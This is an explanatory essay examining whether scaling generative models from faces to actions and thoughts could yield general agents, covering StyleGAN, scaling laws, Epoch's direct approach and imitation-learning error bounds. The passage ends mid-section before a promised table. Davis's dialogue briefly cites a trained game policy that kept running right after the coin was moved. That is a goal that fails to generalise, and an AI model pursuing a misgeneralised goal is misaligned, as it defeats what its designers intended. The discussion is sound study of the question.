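# Would scaling up generative models, from faces to actions and thoughts, produce general agents?

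## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A generative model is a computer program that produces new samples, such as photographs or text, that resemble the examples in its training data. Most today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A training procedure changes these numbers in small steps until the output fits the examples. By the end of 2018, generative models could produce convincing portraits of people who do not exist, and by 2020 they could write pages of readable prose.

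One argument for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) starts from those portraits. A network learned the rules for drawing a face from examples, without anyone writing them down. Courses of action and trains of thought are complicated too, and people have left many records of both, so a bigger network with more examples might learn to produce coherent actions and thoughts in the same way. The result would be a general agent, a system that pursues goals over many steps, across tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it combines several claims that rest on quite different evidence.

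### How a network came to draw faces

Karras, Laine and Aila built StyleGAN, a face generator, at the chip company NVIDIA and described it in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). In a generative adversarial network, engineers train two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores how real photographs and generated images look. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds of image better, and the generator to produce images that score higher.

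StyleGAN starts from 512 random numbers. A small network converts them into settings for 18 layers, which build the picture up from a 4-by-4 grid to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The settings of the coarse layers fix the pose and shape of the face, and those of the fine layers fix colours and skin texture. Separate random noise at each pixel places individual hairs and freckles. Nobody labelled pose or hair in the training data. Karras and colleagues explain that the generator doesn't use per-pixel noise to set the pose because parts of the head would then be inconsistent, which the discriminator would penalise. For a face, coherence means roughly that distant parts of the image fit together.

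The network was small, with 26.2 million parameters, and took about a week to train on eight processors. It learned from 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr. Software had aligned and cropped every photograph, and paid workers had removed statues and paintings, so the network learned only tidy portraits, which are much less varied than photographs of people in general.

Results on other subjects were uneven. Karras and colleagues also trained their generator on bedrooms, cars and cats, and measured quality by comparing the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones (a lower score is better). Faces scored 4.40, bedrooms 2.65, cars 3.27 and cats 8.53. The image sizes differ, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but the researchers described cats as difficult and attributed this to the variation in pose, zoom and background. They also noted that all kinds of generators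 learn rare cases poorly because the data contain few of them. For the sample faces in their paper, they deliberately narrowed the range of random inputs, which raises average quality but reduces variety.

Most image and video generators since then have instead used diffusion, in which a network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. The argument from faces doesn't depend on which procedure produced them.

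### From pictures to sequences of actions

A language model works differently from StyleGAN. It reads a sequence of items, called tokens (usually pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one, appends it and runs the model again. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

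The bar means "given". Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the tokens that came next. The usual measure of error is the prediction loss, the average of −log p over those tokens, measured in nats. A model that gives the true next token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token.

The method is the same whatever the tokens stand for. A post on the blog slatestarscratchpad, comparing StyleGAN with the text generator GPT-2, asked whether a model given half an image could fill in the rest, as GPT-2 continues a text. A model can do this if engineers arrange the pixels in a sequence, as OpenAI did with iGPT. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen cites iGPT among the cases where a plain architecture became competitive with specialised ones once researchers scaled it up.

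Actions fit the format as well. A keystroke is already a discrete item, and engineers can cut the range of a robot's joint into, say, 256 steps and give each step a token. The record of an episode then becomes a trajectory, an alternating sequence of observations and actions: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. Applying the formula to a trajectory produces two kinds of factor:

- p(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), the probability of the next action given everything so far. A rule that maps past observations to a next action is called a policy, so this factor is a policy.
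- p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ), the probability of what comes into view after the action. This factor is a world model, a predictor of how the situation will change.

A network that models whole trajectories predicts both actions and observations, so it contains both a policy and a world model. Training a policy to predict what a demonstrator did is called behaviour cloning. To run the network as an agent, an engineer lets it choose the actions, carries them out, and feeds in the real observations in place of its predicted ones. The model can also write its reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, between an observation and the next action. Those words are tokens like any others.

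An image generator controls every pixel of a portrait, but an agent controls only its own actions, and the world determines everything else that happens.

### The argument in five premises

None of the writers discussed here sets out the step from faces to actions premise by premise, so the argument below is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any particular person. "Distribution" means the range of possible samples together with how likely each one is.

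1. Human faces form a complicated distribution, and a neural network learned to sample from it using examples alone.
2. Sequences of actions, and of written thoughts, also come from distributions, and records of them exist.
3. More parameters and more data, with the computation to use them, are enough for a network to learn those distributions too.
4. A model that generates good sequences will work as an agent once someone connects its actions to the world.
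5. Such an agent would be general.

The first premise holds for cropped portraits. The second is nearly true by definition, since any set of records defines a distribution, but not every distribution yields good samples. Nearly every photograph of a face shows a real face, so a typical sample is a success. Records of action include mistakes, so a typical sample of human chess moves is only as good as a typical human's play. Thoughts are harder still to collect, because people write down their conclusions far more often than the steps that led to them.

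The argument depends mostly on premise 3. "Enough" could mean enough at some size, however enormous, or enough at a size that somebody can pay for, and only the second sense supports a forecast. Success on one complicated distribution is also weak evidence of success on another. A reader's comment on Zack M. Davis's essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024) illustrates this with two problems. In the first, the answer depends only on whether a few fixed positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones, with a little noise added. A tiny circuit can compute it, but in practice networks need exponential size to learn it. The second is predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which scientists failed to solve for decades and networks then learned from messy data. The commenter knows of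 no measure of complexity that would have predicted which problem networks could learn. If that is right, the complexity of faces is weak evidence about whether networks can learn actions, in either direction, and experiments have to settle the question.

Premise 4 changes the standard of success from resembling the training photographs, which is enough for a generated face, to making progress toward a goal. A sequence of actions could closely resemble competent behaviour and still fail at a crucial step.

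The fifth premise does not follow from the other four. A network trained only on chess games might satisfy premises 2, 3 and 4 and still play only chess. Similarly, a StyleGAN trained on faces does not generate cats, and Karras and colleagues had to train on cats to get them. Generality presumably has to come from training data so varied that predicting it well includes handling unfamiliar tasks.

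### Three readings of "the same method"

The argument changes a good deal depending on what is assumed to carry over from pictures. On the first reading, weight transfer, engineers reuse the parameters a network learned on one modality, or kind of data, to learn or perform in another. On the second, recipe transfer, they reuse the architecture, the training objective and the practice of scaling up, but with new weights and new data. StyleGAN's cats are a small example of this. The third reading adds reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward based on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it.

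| Reading | What images contribute | Which premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight transfer | Parameters already trained | All five, with premise 1 strengthened: what the network learned from images must also help with actions. Premise 3 then asks for less action data. |
| Recipe transfer | A precedent for the method | Premises 2 to 5 as written. Premise 1 is only an encouraging example, and imitation of records has to be enough. |
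| Recipe plus reinforcement learning | A precedent for the first stage of training | Premises 2 and 5, with weaker versions of 3 and 4, because imitation only has to give a usable start. It adds a premise: rewards exist for enough tasks, and skill gained on them spreads to others. |

Robotics companies face this choice in practice. Generalist AI, which has a product to promote, describes both options in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025). It says its field usually starts from models pretrained on images and text, which brings over their broad knowledge of what things are (weight transfer). It says the field has lacked scaling on robot data itself, with error curves as predictable as those of language models (recipe transfer).

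The line between the second and third readings is less firm than the table suggests. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, argued in *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) that large amounts of diverse data matter more to generalisation than clever model design. In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021), he summed up a further step, that generalisation might achieve some of what engineers use reinforcement learning for. Suppose a model trains on trajectories of mixed quality, each labelled with how well it turned out. An engineer can then request a better result than any in the data and rely on the model to generalise to it, as it would to any other unfamiliar case. If this worked broadly, recipe transfer could produce behaviour better than its demonstrators'. Jang proposed this tentatively, as a design principle.

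StyleGAN is also an awkward precedent for pure imitation, because its generator learned from scores on whole images it had produced, rather than by predicting the next piece of a stored photograph. In that respect, its training resembles reinforcement learning more than behaviour cloning. But the scores came from a second network, the discriminator, so training could calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score. An agent acting in the world can't calculate how to improve its actions in this way.

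### Branwen's scaling hypothesis

The best-known defence of something like premise 3 is Branwen's essay, written in response to GPT-3, OpenAI's text model of May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2 and more than 6,000 times as many as StyleGAN. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token of internet text, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Branwen took this as support for the scaling hypothesis that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at sufficient scale. In its strong form, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasts this with a weak form, which he attributes to DeepMind, where researchers must still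 invent the right algorithms piece by piece before scaling each one.

Branwen argues that predicting text well eventually requires a network to reason. He measures prediction error in bits per character (a bit is 0.69 nats). Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is reduces it to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Somewhere between 1 and 2, the text sounds human for a few sentences, until it contradicts itself, for example by treating a living character as dead. People reach about 0.7. In his account, closing the remaining gap requires difficult tasks such as keeping track of who is alive, knowing that ice cream in a freezer stays frozen, and following the schemes of a dozen dinner guests. The gains are tiny on average: always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" after a name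 reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. But a model cannot make all these gains by memorising, he argues, because at some point the procedure for addition takes less space to store than a table of sums.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* also lists reasons to doubt its argument. Branwen admits that the argument had long felt to him like a magic trick. Other schemes solve intelligence in theory but need computers larger than the universe. Training might require more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 kept improving along the predicted curve, though that is evidence only about text, at one scale. In an imagined dialogue, he is asked what a further fall in error would bring, and he replies that he doesn't know and is aware of nobody who does.

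Others gave the doubts more weight. The essay *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* suggested that models like GPT-3 might be unable to perform some of the computations that general intelligence requires, though its author said he had very low confidence in this and warned readers in 2023 not to assume he still agreed with the essay. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that the success of generative models does not show that they understand. It says these models became prominent because they scaled well on existing hardware, and that adding more modalities to a network is not a clear path to AGI.

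Branwen is bolder about premise 4. He argues in a later appendix to the essay that GPT-3 already performs behaviour cloning, because its training text records real and fictional people making plans and carrying them out. "A sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent just is an agent," he writes. His example is SayCan, a Google system in which a language model chose the steps for a real robot that fetched a can of Coke on request. The writer known as Janus found this framing unnatural and compared it to calling physics an agent that cares only about obeying its own laws. Branwen replied that treating a system as if it had goals is often the easiest way to predict it, and that a network trained to predict might well learn the same shortcut. He concedes that nobody can say in advance how much data this would take, or how varied the data would need to be.

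Branwen counts image collections among the data that carry traces of agency, because they show people in the middle of doing things. Aligned and cropped portraits show almost none of this. A broad image or video model might learn something about action, but StyleGAN's 70,000 faces are a poor source for it, which is a problem for weight transfer.

His expectation for the whole system fits the third reading. He borrows Yann LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which learning from raw data is the cake itself and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. In 2020 he wondered whether GPT-3 would start a race towards a far larger model of text, video and robot data that would serve as the backbone of a reinforcement-learning agent trained on thousands of tasks. In October 2025 he added a note answering, "Roughly, yes."

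### Text, images and decisions in Davis's dialogue

Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between the hopeful Simplicia and the gloomy Doomimir, makes the inference from pictures to decisions most plainly. Simplicia observes that almost no possible program speaks fluent English or draws photorealistic images, yet GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney exist. If building them was a matter of engineering, she sees no theoretical barrier to engineering "friendly and moral real-world decisionmaking" too.

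Doomimir doubts that learning intelligent behaviour is comparable to learning to generate faces. He says a messy task has many solutions that agree on the training examples but differ elsewhere. He also argues that intelligence is useful because it finds new behaviour in a changing environment, which a fixed repertoire can't do. Simplicia answers with cases where training found the intended solution. For example, small networks trained on part of the table for clock arithmetic learned a real algorithm and got the unseen sums right. She concedes that training failed in one video game, where a policy trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level kept running to the right even when the designers had moved the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted that failure.

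The two disagree about whether a powerful system would want what people want. Neither doubts that such a system can exist, so the dialogue provides the structure of the argument from faces but very little evidence for its conclusion. Doomimir's remark about search still bears on premise 4, and Davis partly agrees with it when writing in his own voice. In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, he treats a trained network as a curve fitted to examples. He can't rule out that an agent might emerge inside one at some scale, but he guesses that somebody will build an agent on purpose, with such networks as critical components. His examples are AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero. In AlphaGo, one network estimates which moves are promising, another estimates who is winning, and a separate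 search procedure uses both to choose the move. In AlphaZero, training also brings the move predictions closer to the search's results.

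## What low prediction error implies about long sequences

Branwen didn't know which abilities a further fall in prediction error would bring, so his essay leaves open how much scaling is "enough" for premise 3. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to estimate this in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, written for Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch calls their method the direct approach. They ask how low a model's error must fall before an expert reader can no longer tell a long stretch of its output from a person's, and how much computation that would take. They assume that a model that passes for a human scientist over the length of a paper can do the work that goes into a paper.

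The argument from low prediction error is the strongest formal case for scaling because it derives coherence over long sequences from a quantity engineers measure. The mathematics behind that derivation is mostly sound, but the step from coherence to competence is much weaker.

### Why small errors add up

Even a perfect predictor of human text would have some loss, because people in the same situation write different things. Let p be the probability that a person writes a particular next token, given the text so far, and q the probability that the model assigns to it. Averaging over human text:

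- the model's loss is the average of −log q
- the lowest possible loss is the average of −log p
- the reducible loss is the difference, which is the average of log(p/q)

Information theorists call this difference the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the human ones exactly.

The reducible loss also determines how quickly a judge can tell a person from a model. Imagine an ideal judge who knows p and q, starts with even odds and reads one token at a time. Each token multiplies the odds in favour of a human author by p/q. If people continue "the kettle" with "whistled" one time in 50, and the model does so one time in 100, seeing that word doubles the odds. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, and on human text each token adds the reducible loss, d, on average. So:

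- evidence after n tokens ≈ n × d
- tokens needed to reach odds of r to 1 ≈ ln r / d

Individual tokens are often evidence for the wrong answer, so the judge's confidence rises unevenly and the second formula gives only an average. Liu (2024) concludes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the reducible loss doubles the length of text a model can produce before the judge catches it. Strictly, that length depends on the average of log(q/p) over the model's own text, which ordinary training doesn't measure. Liu assumes that this average is close to the reducible loss when the model is close to human, which is reasonable for a good language model but fails badly for some image generators.

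Barnett and Besiroglu also assume that language is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that any sufficiently long sample has the same statistics as any other. They admit that real language isn't like this, and the difference matters because a model's average loss doesn't show how unevenly it performs. Suppose that 1% of all text consists of proofs, and that a model's reducible loss is 1 nat per token on proofs and 0.1 on everything else. Its average is 0.109. If engineers then eliminated the reducible loss on everything except proofs, the average would fall to 0.01 and the model would pass for human about eleven times as long, even though its proofs hadn't improved.

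### A worked example

To get from computation to reducible loss, the direct approach uses a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size and training data. The usual form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term with N is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the term with D is the penalty for too little data. Together the two penalties make up the reducible loss.

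In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, mostly far smaller than GPT-3, and fitted the curve

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They used their results to choose the size of a larger model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those values, the size penalty is about 0.083 nats and the data penalty about 0.163, for a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats per token. Each token of human text therefore multiplies an ideal judge's odds by about 1.28, and the judge reaches ten to one after about nine tokens (ln 10 / 0.25), or roughly eight words.

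The published curve was wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had introduced a further error. Their corrected curve is

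L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, this gives a reducible loss of about 0.16 nats, and the ideal judge needs about 15 tokens. The table also includes judges who extract evidence 10 and 53 times more slowly, for reasons explained below.

| Fit | Floor (nats) | Reducible loss (nats) | Ideal judge (tokens) | 10 times slower | 53 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.69 | 0.247 | 9 | 93 | 500 |
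| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.227 | 10 | 101 | 540 |
| Corrected | 1.817 | 0.157 | 15 | 147 | 780 |

The correction barely changed the total loss that the formula predicts for Chinchilla, from 1.94 to 1.97. It mostly changed how much of that loss counts as floor, which is difficult to check. Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor a standard error of 0.03 nats. To keep an ideal judge's odds below ten to one for 1,000 tokens, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.0023 nats, less than a tenth of that standard error. Engineers couldn't confirm that a model had reached this target by subtracting the floor from its measured loss.

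There is also no general way to prove that a floor is real. Liu gives the example of digits taken from far along the decimal expansion of π. They look random, with an apparent entropy of ln 10 nats per digit, but anyone who recognises the sequence can predict every one of them. Similarly, part of the fitted floor for human text may come from structure that this family of models can't find, rather than from randomness. If so, a model could reach the fitted floor and still lack the ability needed to find that structure.

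### How much text a human judge needs

A human reader does not know p or q, and nobody reliably spots GPT-style text after 15 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu handle this by dividing every piece of evidence by a constant s, the slowdown factor. A judge with a slowdown of 10 needs ten times as much text as an ideal judge:

tokens needed ≈ s × ln r / d

They show that a judge who notices only one clue in ten would be equally slow on average. To measure the slowdown factor, they propose an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Researchers would then compare the stopping points with those of an ideal judge. Liu points out that nobody can calculate the ideal judge's answer for human text, because a phrase such as "technically fork" might never appear in the whole collection, so its true probability is unknown. He suggests asking people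 to tell two language models apart instead, since both sets of probabilities would be available.

Without such data, Epoch AI polled its own staff. Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median slowdown of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290, and Epoch calls this perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Liu estimated the slowdown from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person. By his count, players were right 60 to 70% of the time after reading 30 to 50 tokens, which corresponds to between 0.01 and 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Under the original scaling law, an ideal judge of GPT-4 would get about 0.14 nats per token, which implies a slowdown between 5 and 14. This estimate is rough because the game used several models whose loss curves were never published, and because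 players could ask questions, whereas the theory assumes a judge who only reads.

A constant slowdown may also be the wrong model of human judgement. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objects that people who knew they were slow could correct for it. He suspects that judges also sometimes take evidence for a machine as evidence for a human. He adds that the method assumes a judge stops very close to the chosen level of confidence. This assumption fails if the judge learns almost nothing for a long time and then suddenly becomes certain, as can happen when a model is nearly perfect except for rare, obvious mistakes, such as misshapen hands in a picture or an unnatural move in chess.

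### Why convincing faces are weak evidence

Research on generated faces supports Sempere's point about error rates. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people can't distinguish faces made by StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, from real photographs, and often find them more realistic. The paper's own study, with newer generators, extends the result to faces the viewers already know. Because people lean towards the wrong answer, slowness alone can't explain their errors. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* mentions that people may lean this way because generated faces look more average and more familiar than real ones, which they take for realism.

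So a face that fools people may still be far from the true distribution. Detection programs can use evidence that people miss. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* says they look for odd symmetry and differences in an image's frequency spectrum. But these programs aren't ideal judges either, and *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* describes current tools as too inaccurate. Skill at judging also doesn't seem to transfer well between kinds of data. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that people who are good at spotting synthetic faces aren't necessarily good at spotting synthetic voices. A slowdown factor measured on pictures would therefore be a poor guide to the factor for text or actions.

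Generating a portrait is also a short test, because a portrait describes one moment. It contains millions of numbers, but a person sees them in one glance, and nothing in it has to follow from something that happened a thousand steps earlier. Similarly, passing for human over eight words at a time would not show that a language model could write a book.

The most serious weakness concerns what a generator leaves out. Suppose half of all real portraits show people wearing glasses, and a generator draws flawless portraits but never draws glasses. Even an ideal judge gets odds of only two to one from each picture that it came from the generator, because the generator is exactly twice as likely as a camera to produce a face without glasses. The judge would need four pictures to pass ten to one, and somebody who saw only one would have no good reason for suspicion. But the judge can rule out the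 generator as soon as a real portrait with glasses appears, and the generator's prediction loss on real portraits is infinite because it assigns those with glasses a probability of zero.

Training on prediction loss severely penalizes this kind of omission. Adversarial training penalizes it only weakly, because the generator learns from the scores of the images it does produce. StyleGAN doesn't assign images probabilities that anyone could use to calculate its prediction loss, so nobody can place it on a curve like Chinchilla's. Karras and colleagues remarked on rare cases and deliberately narrowed the range of samples they displayed, which suggests that incomplete coverage was also a problem in practice. The same fault could be serious in an agent, because a policy that never produced one rare action, such as stopping to ask for help, would look normal nearly all the time.

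Success with faces is therefore a weaker precedent for applying the same recipe to actions and thoughts than the pictures suggest. Language modelling is the better precedent, because its training measures how well the model fits the whole distribution, and the direct approach can at least be applied.

### The price of a convincing paper

According to Liu, the original fit gives a reducible loss of about 1070/C^0.154 when engineers divide a computing budget of C basic arithmetic operations (FLOP) optimally between parameters and data. Because the exponent is so small, 100 times as much computation only doubles the length over which a model passes for human.

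Liu applies this to GPT-4, assuming that it took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million to train, and that the judge has a slowdown of 10. The judge should then need about 170 tokens, or 150 words, to detect GPT-4. Going undetected for a 4,000-word scientific paper, which is 27 times as long, would require about two billion times the computation and cost 200 years of world economic output at 2023 prices. Liu concludes that the first AGI will almost certainly not be just a scaled-up GPT and must include something else, such as better data or a better architecture.

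The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. With the exponents of the corrected fit and the same 150-word starting point, the multiplier falls from two billion to about 100 million, and the cost falls to roughly ten years of world output. The slowdown factor matters even more. A higher factor means the judge is easier to fool, which makes the target easier to reach without improving the model. If the factor is 53, as in Epoch's poll, instead of 10, the computation needed under the original law falls by a factor of about 50,000, and Liu's cost estimate falls to around $400 billion.

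Epoch AI used the same scaling law and reached a far more optimistic forecast. It required a model to pass for human over 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, a range again taken from a staff poll, and added projections for cheaper hardware, better algorithms and rising investment. It also lowered its estimates because the direct approach gives an upper bound. It arrived at a 57% chance of AI that transforms the economy by 2030, but warned readers not to take this as its authors' overall opinion. The forecast differs from Liu's mainly because of assumptions about judges and future progress, which the scaling law doesn't provide.

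A forecast of this kind also extends the fitted curve far beyond the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training results, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for curves that matched each set at least as well as the one produced by the standard fitting method. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run, estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good curves by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of the difference came from imperfect fitting, but on artificial data they found a 75-fold difference between two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit. On Liu's assumptions, imitating a paper-length text would take about eleven orders of magnitude more computation than Chinchilla's own training run, so the uncertainty there must be much greater.

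Scaling laws are still useful to engineers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that Chinchilla's advice about balancing parameters and data holds after the correction. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that a study's conclusions can depend on choices about training and curve fitting, which researchers often fail to report. Advice about dividing a given compute budget needs much less precision than a claim about how much compute it would take for a machine to become a scientist. All these curves describe text, and other kinds of data have their own curves.

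Training data may run out first. *Will scaling work?* (Patel 2023) presents a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic assumes that a model would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training to write a convincing scientific paper, and calculates that this would require 100,000 times more text than seems to exist. The Believer replies that models might generate their own training data. Patel himself thought that a model whose prediction error reached the floor of the curve could automate most intellectual work, but that nobody would get close to that floor without synthetic data.

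### From passing for human to doing the work

Barnett and Besiroglu's central assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence", an idea they trace to Alan Turing's imitation game. Their example is a chess program whose play a grandmaster can distinguish from another grandmaster's only after 250 moves. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program is probably about as strong as a grandmaster. They don't claim the reverse, since a Go program can be easy to recognise because it is far stronger than any human. They treat their compute estimate as an upper bound because somebody may find a way to reach the same ability with less compute than imitation requires.

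A low enough prediction error guarantees that a model performs nearly like a human over long sequences. By Pinsker's inequality, the chance of any outcome over n tokens, such as a proof being correct, differs between human and model by at most √(n × d / 2), where d is the model's reducible loss in nats per token. Guaranteeing a success rate within ten percentage points of a human's on a 1,000-token task requires d to be no more than 0.00002. Chinchilla's reducible loss on the corrected fit is about 8,000 times larger. A model without this guarantee could still do well, because many of its differences from human writing are harmless choices of wording.

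The direct approach sets a far easier standard. When an ideal judge reaches ten to one, n × d is about 2.3, and Pinsker's inequality then puts no limit on the difference in success. With a slowdown of 10, n × d rises to 23. A generated paper could pass as human-written from start to finish and still contain a false step that the human reader missed. The slowdown factor makes the theory more realistic about human judges, but it also removes much of the reason to believe that a model is competent because its output passes for human.

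The choice of text also matters, because the Chinchilla curve describes prediction error on internet text, and predicting shopping pages more accurately may do little for science. Papers leave out most of the work behind them, so a model trained on finished papers could imitate them without being able to do the research. For the same reason, a paper's length is a poor measure of how long its author had to think coherently. Barnett and Besiroglu concede that the right length to require is extremely speculative. Acting adds a separate problem, because a model's mistakes change the situations it meets later.

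Patel's Skeptic makes the related objection that language models already predict the next token better than people do, yet people are still better at much of the work. This doesn't refute the direct approach, which compares a model's output with human output and doesn't require humans to be good at predicting tokens. It does show that comparing models with people on prediction loss is not a useful way to measure ability.

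Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate the claim that loss falls along a predictable curve from the claim that new abilities will appear as it falls. Advocates of scaling tend to combine the two. The first is testable because the curve could flatten, but in their view the second is not testable unless somebody specifies which abilities will appear and when. They add that some abilities only seem to appear suddenly because the scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers. The direct approach is more testable than most scaling claims because it predicts how much text a judge will need. But Barnett and Besiroglu said that nobody had tested it, and a successful test would confirm only the prediction about judges.

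### How long it takes to see whether an action was good

Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines (2020) estimates the computation needed for transformative AI by comparing it with biological quantities such as the size of the human brain. One of its main variables is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a system must go through, on average, before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. The computation needed for training is proportional to this length. All else being equal, a skill that takes a month to evaluate needs about 43,000 times as much computation to train as one that takes a minute.

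Next-token prediction has almost the shortest possible horizon, since the correct answer arrives immediately after every guess. Face generation is similar, because the discriminator scores each picture as soon as the generator makes it. Running a company or choosing a research programme is at the other extreme, because a single result may take years. Cotra's framework gives a specific reason to doubt that success with faces carries over to agency, even if the two distributions were equally complex.

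Imitation might avoid the problem, because in behaviour cloning every recorded action gives the model an immediate training target, even when the action was part of a year-long project. However, the model also learns to copy the demonstrator's mistakes. Effective horizon length therefore matters most for the third reading of the argument, which relies on reinforcement learning.

Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Cotra's method as complex and dependent on many free choices. Its estimates of the required computation span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and it makes few testable predictions about intermediate systems. The horizon is also hard to define for a system that begins with imitation. Patel's Believer argues that once a pretrained model completes a 500-line programming task one time in a hundred, trainers can reward those successes until they become common and then move on to 1,000 lines.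 Each stage would begin with a system that already had most of the necessary skills, so an estimate based on learning the whole task from delayed results would greatly overstate the training required. The Skeptic answers that nobody had yet shown reinforcement learning adding to a language model's underlying abilities rather than bringing out existing ones. This exchange dates from December 2023, before large reasoning models provided a direct test of the question.

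## What happens when a generator's outputs become actions

The direct approach assumes that people only read a model's output. Similarly, a portrait generator's picture is only shown on a screen, and the next one starts from fresh random numbers, so a crooked ear in one portrait doesn't affect the next. A language model's errors can affect its later output, because each word it generates becomes part of its input. An agent's output also changes the world, and the world then determines the agent's next input.

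Suppose engineers train a network to steer a car by behaviour cloning, using recordings of a careful driver. Trouble can develop as follows:

1. Each training example pairs a camera image with the driver's steering at that moment. The driver is careful, so nearly every image shows the road from the middle of the lane.
2. On the road, the network steers slightly too far to the left. In training, an error of this size would have cost almost nothing.
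3. The car drifts left, and the next camera image shows a view that the driver rarely produced.
4. The network has seen few such views, so its next error will probably be larger. The recordings contain almost no examples of how to get back to the middle.

The network's own steering has caused distribution shift, a difference between the situations it saw in training and those it meets in use. It was trained on histories that the demonstrator produced, but in use it produces the histories itself. Its prediction loss on the recordings therefore measures its error only in situations the demonstrator encountered.

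### How fast mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's, averaged over situations the demonstrator meets. Let T be the horizon, which is the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then:

policy's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε

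The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, so the chance of having made one by the end is at most about Tε. A mistake can then spoil all the remaining steps, of which there may be nearly T, which adds the second factor of T.

The bound describes the worst case, but some simple tasks come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen for mistakes in predicting a sequence. The formula fits the task of continuing 0, 1, 0, 1 by looking only at the previous digit. After one slip, the policy is out of phase and gets every digit wrong until a second slip corrects it.

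The same paper introduces a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They let it act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the demonstrator for the right action in each. They add those answers to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. The driver in the example would have to say how to steer from the edge of the lane, a situation the original recordings hardly ever showed.

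With this kind of training, the extra cost is at most about uTε. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches. If the demonstrator could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

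The table compares these quantities for a policy with an error rate of one in a thousand. The last column assumes that a mistake takes at most five steps to repair.

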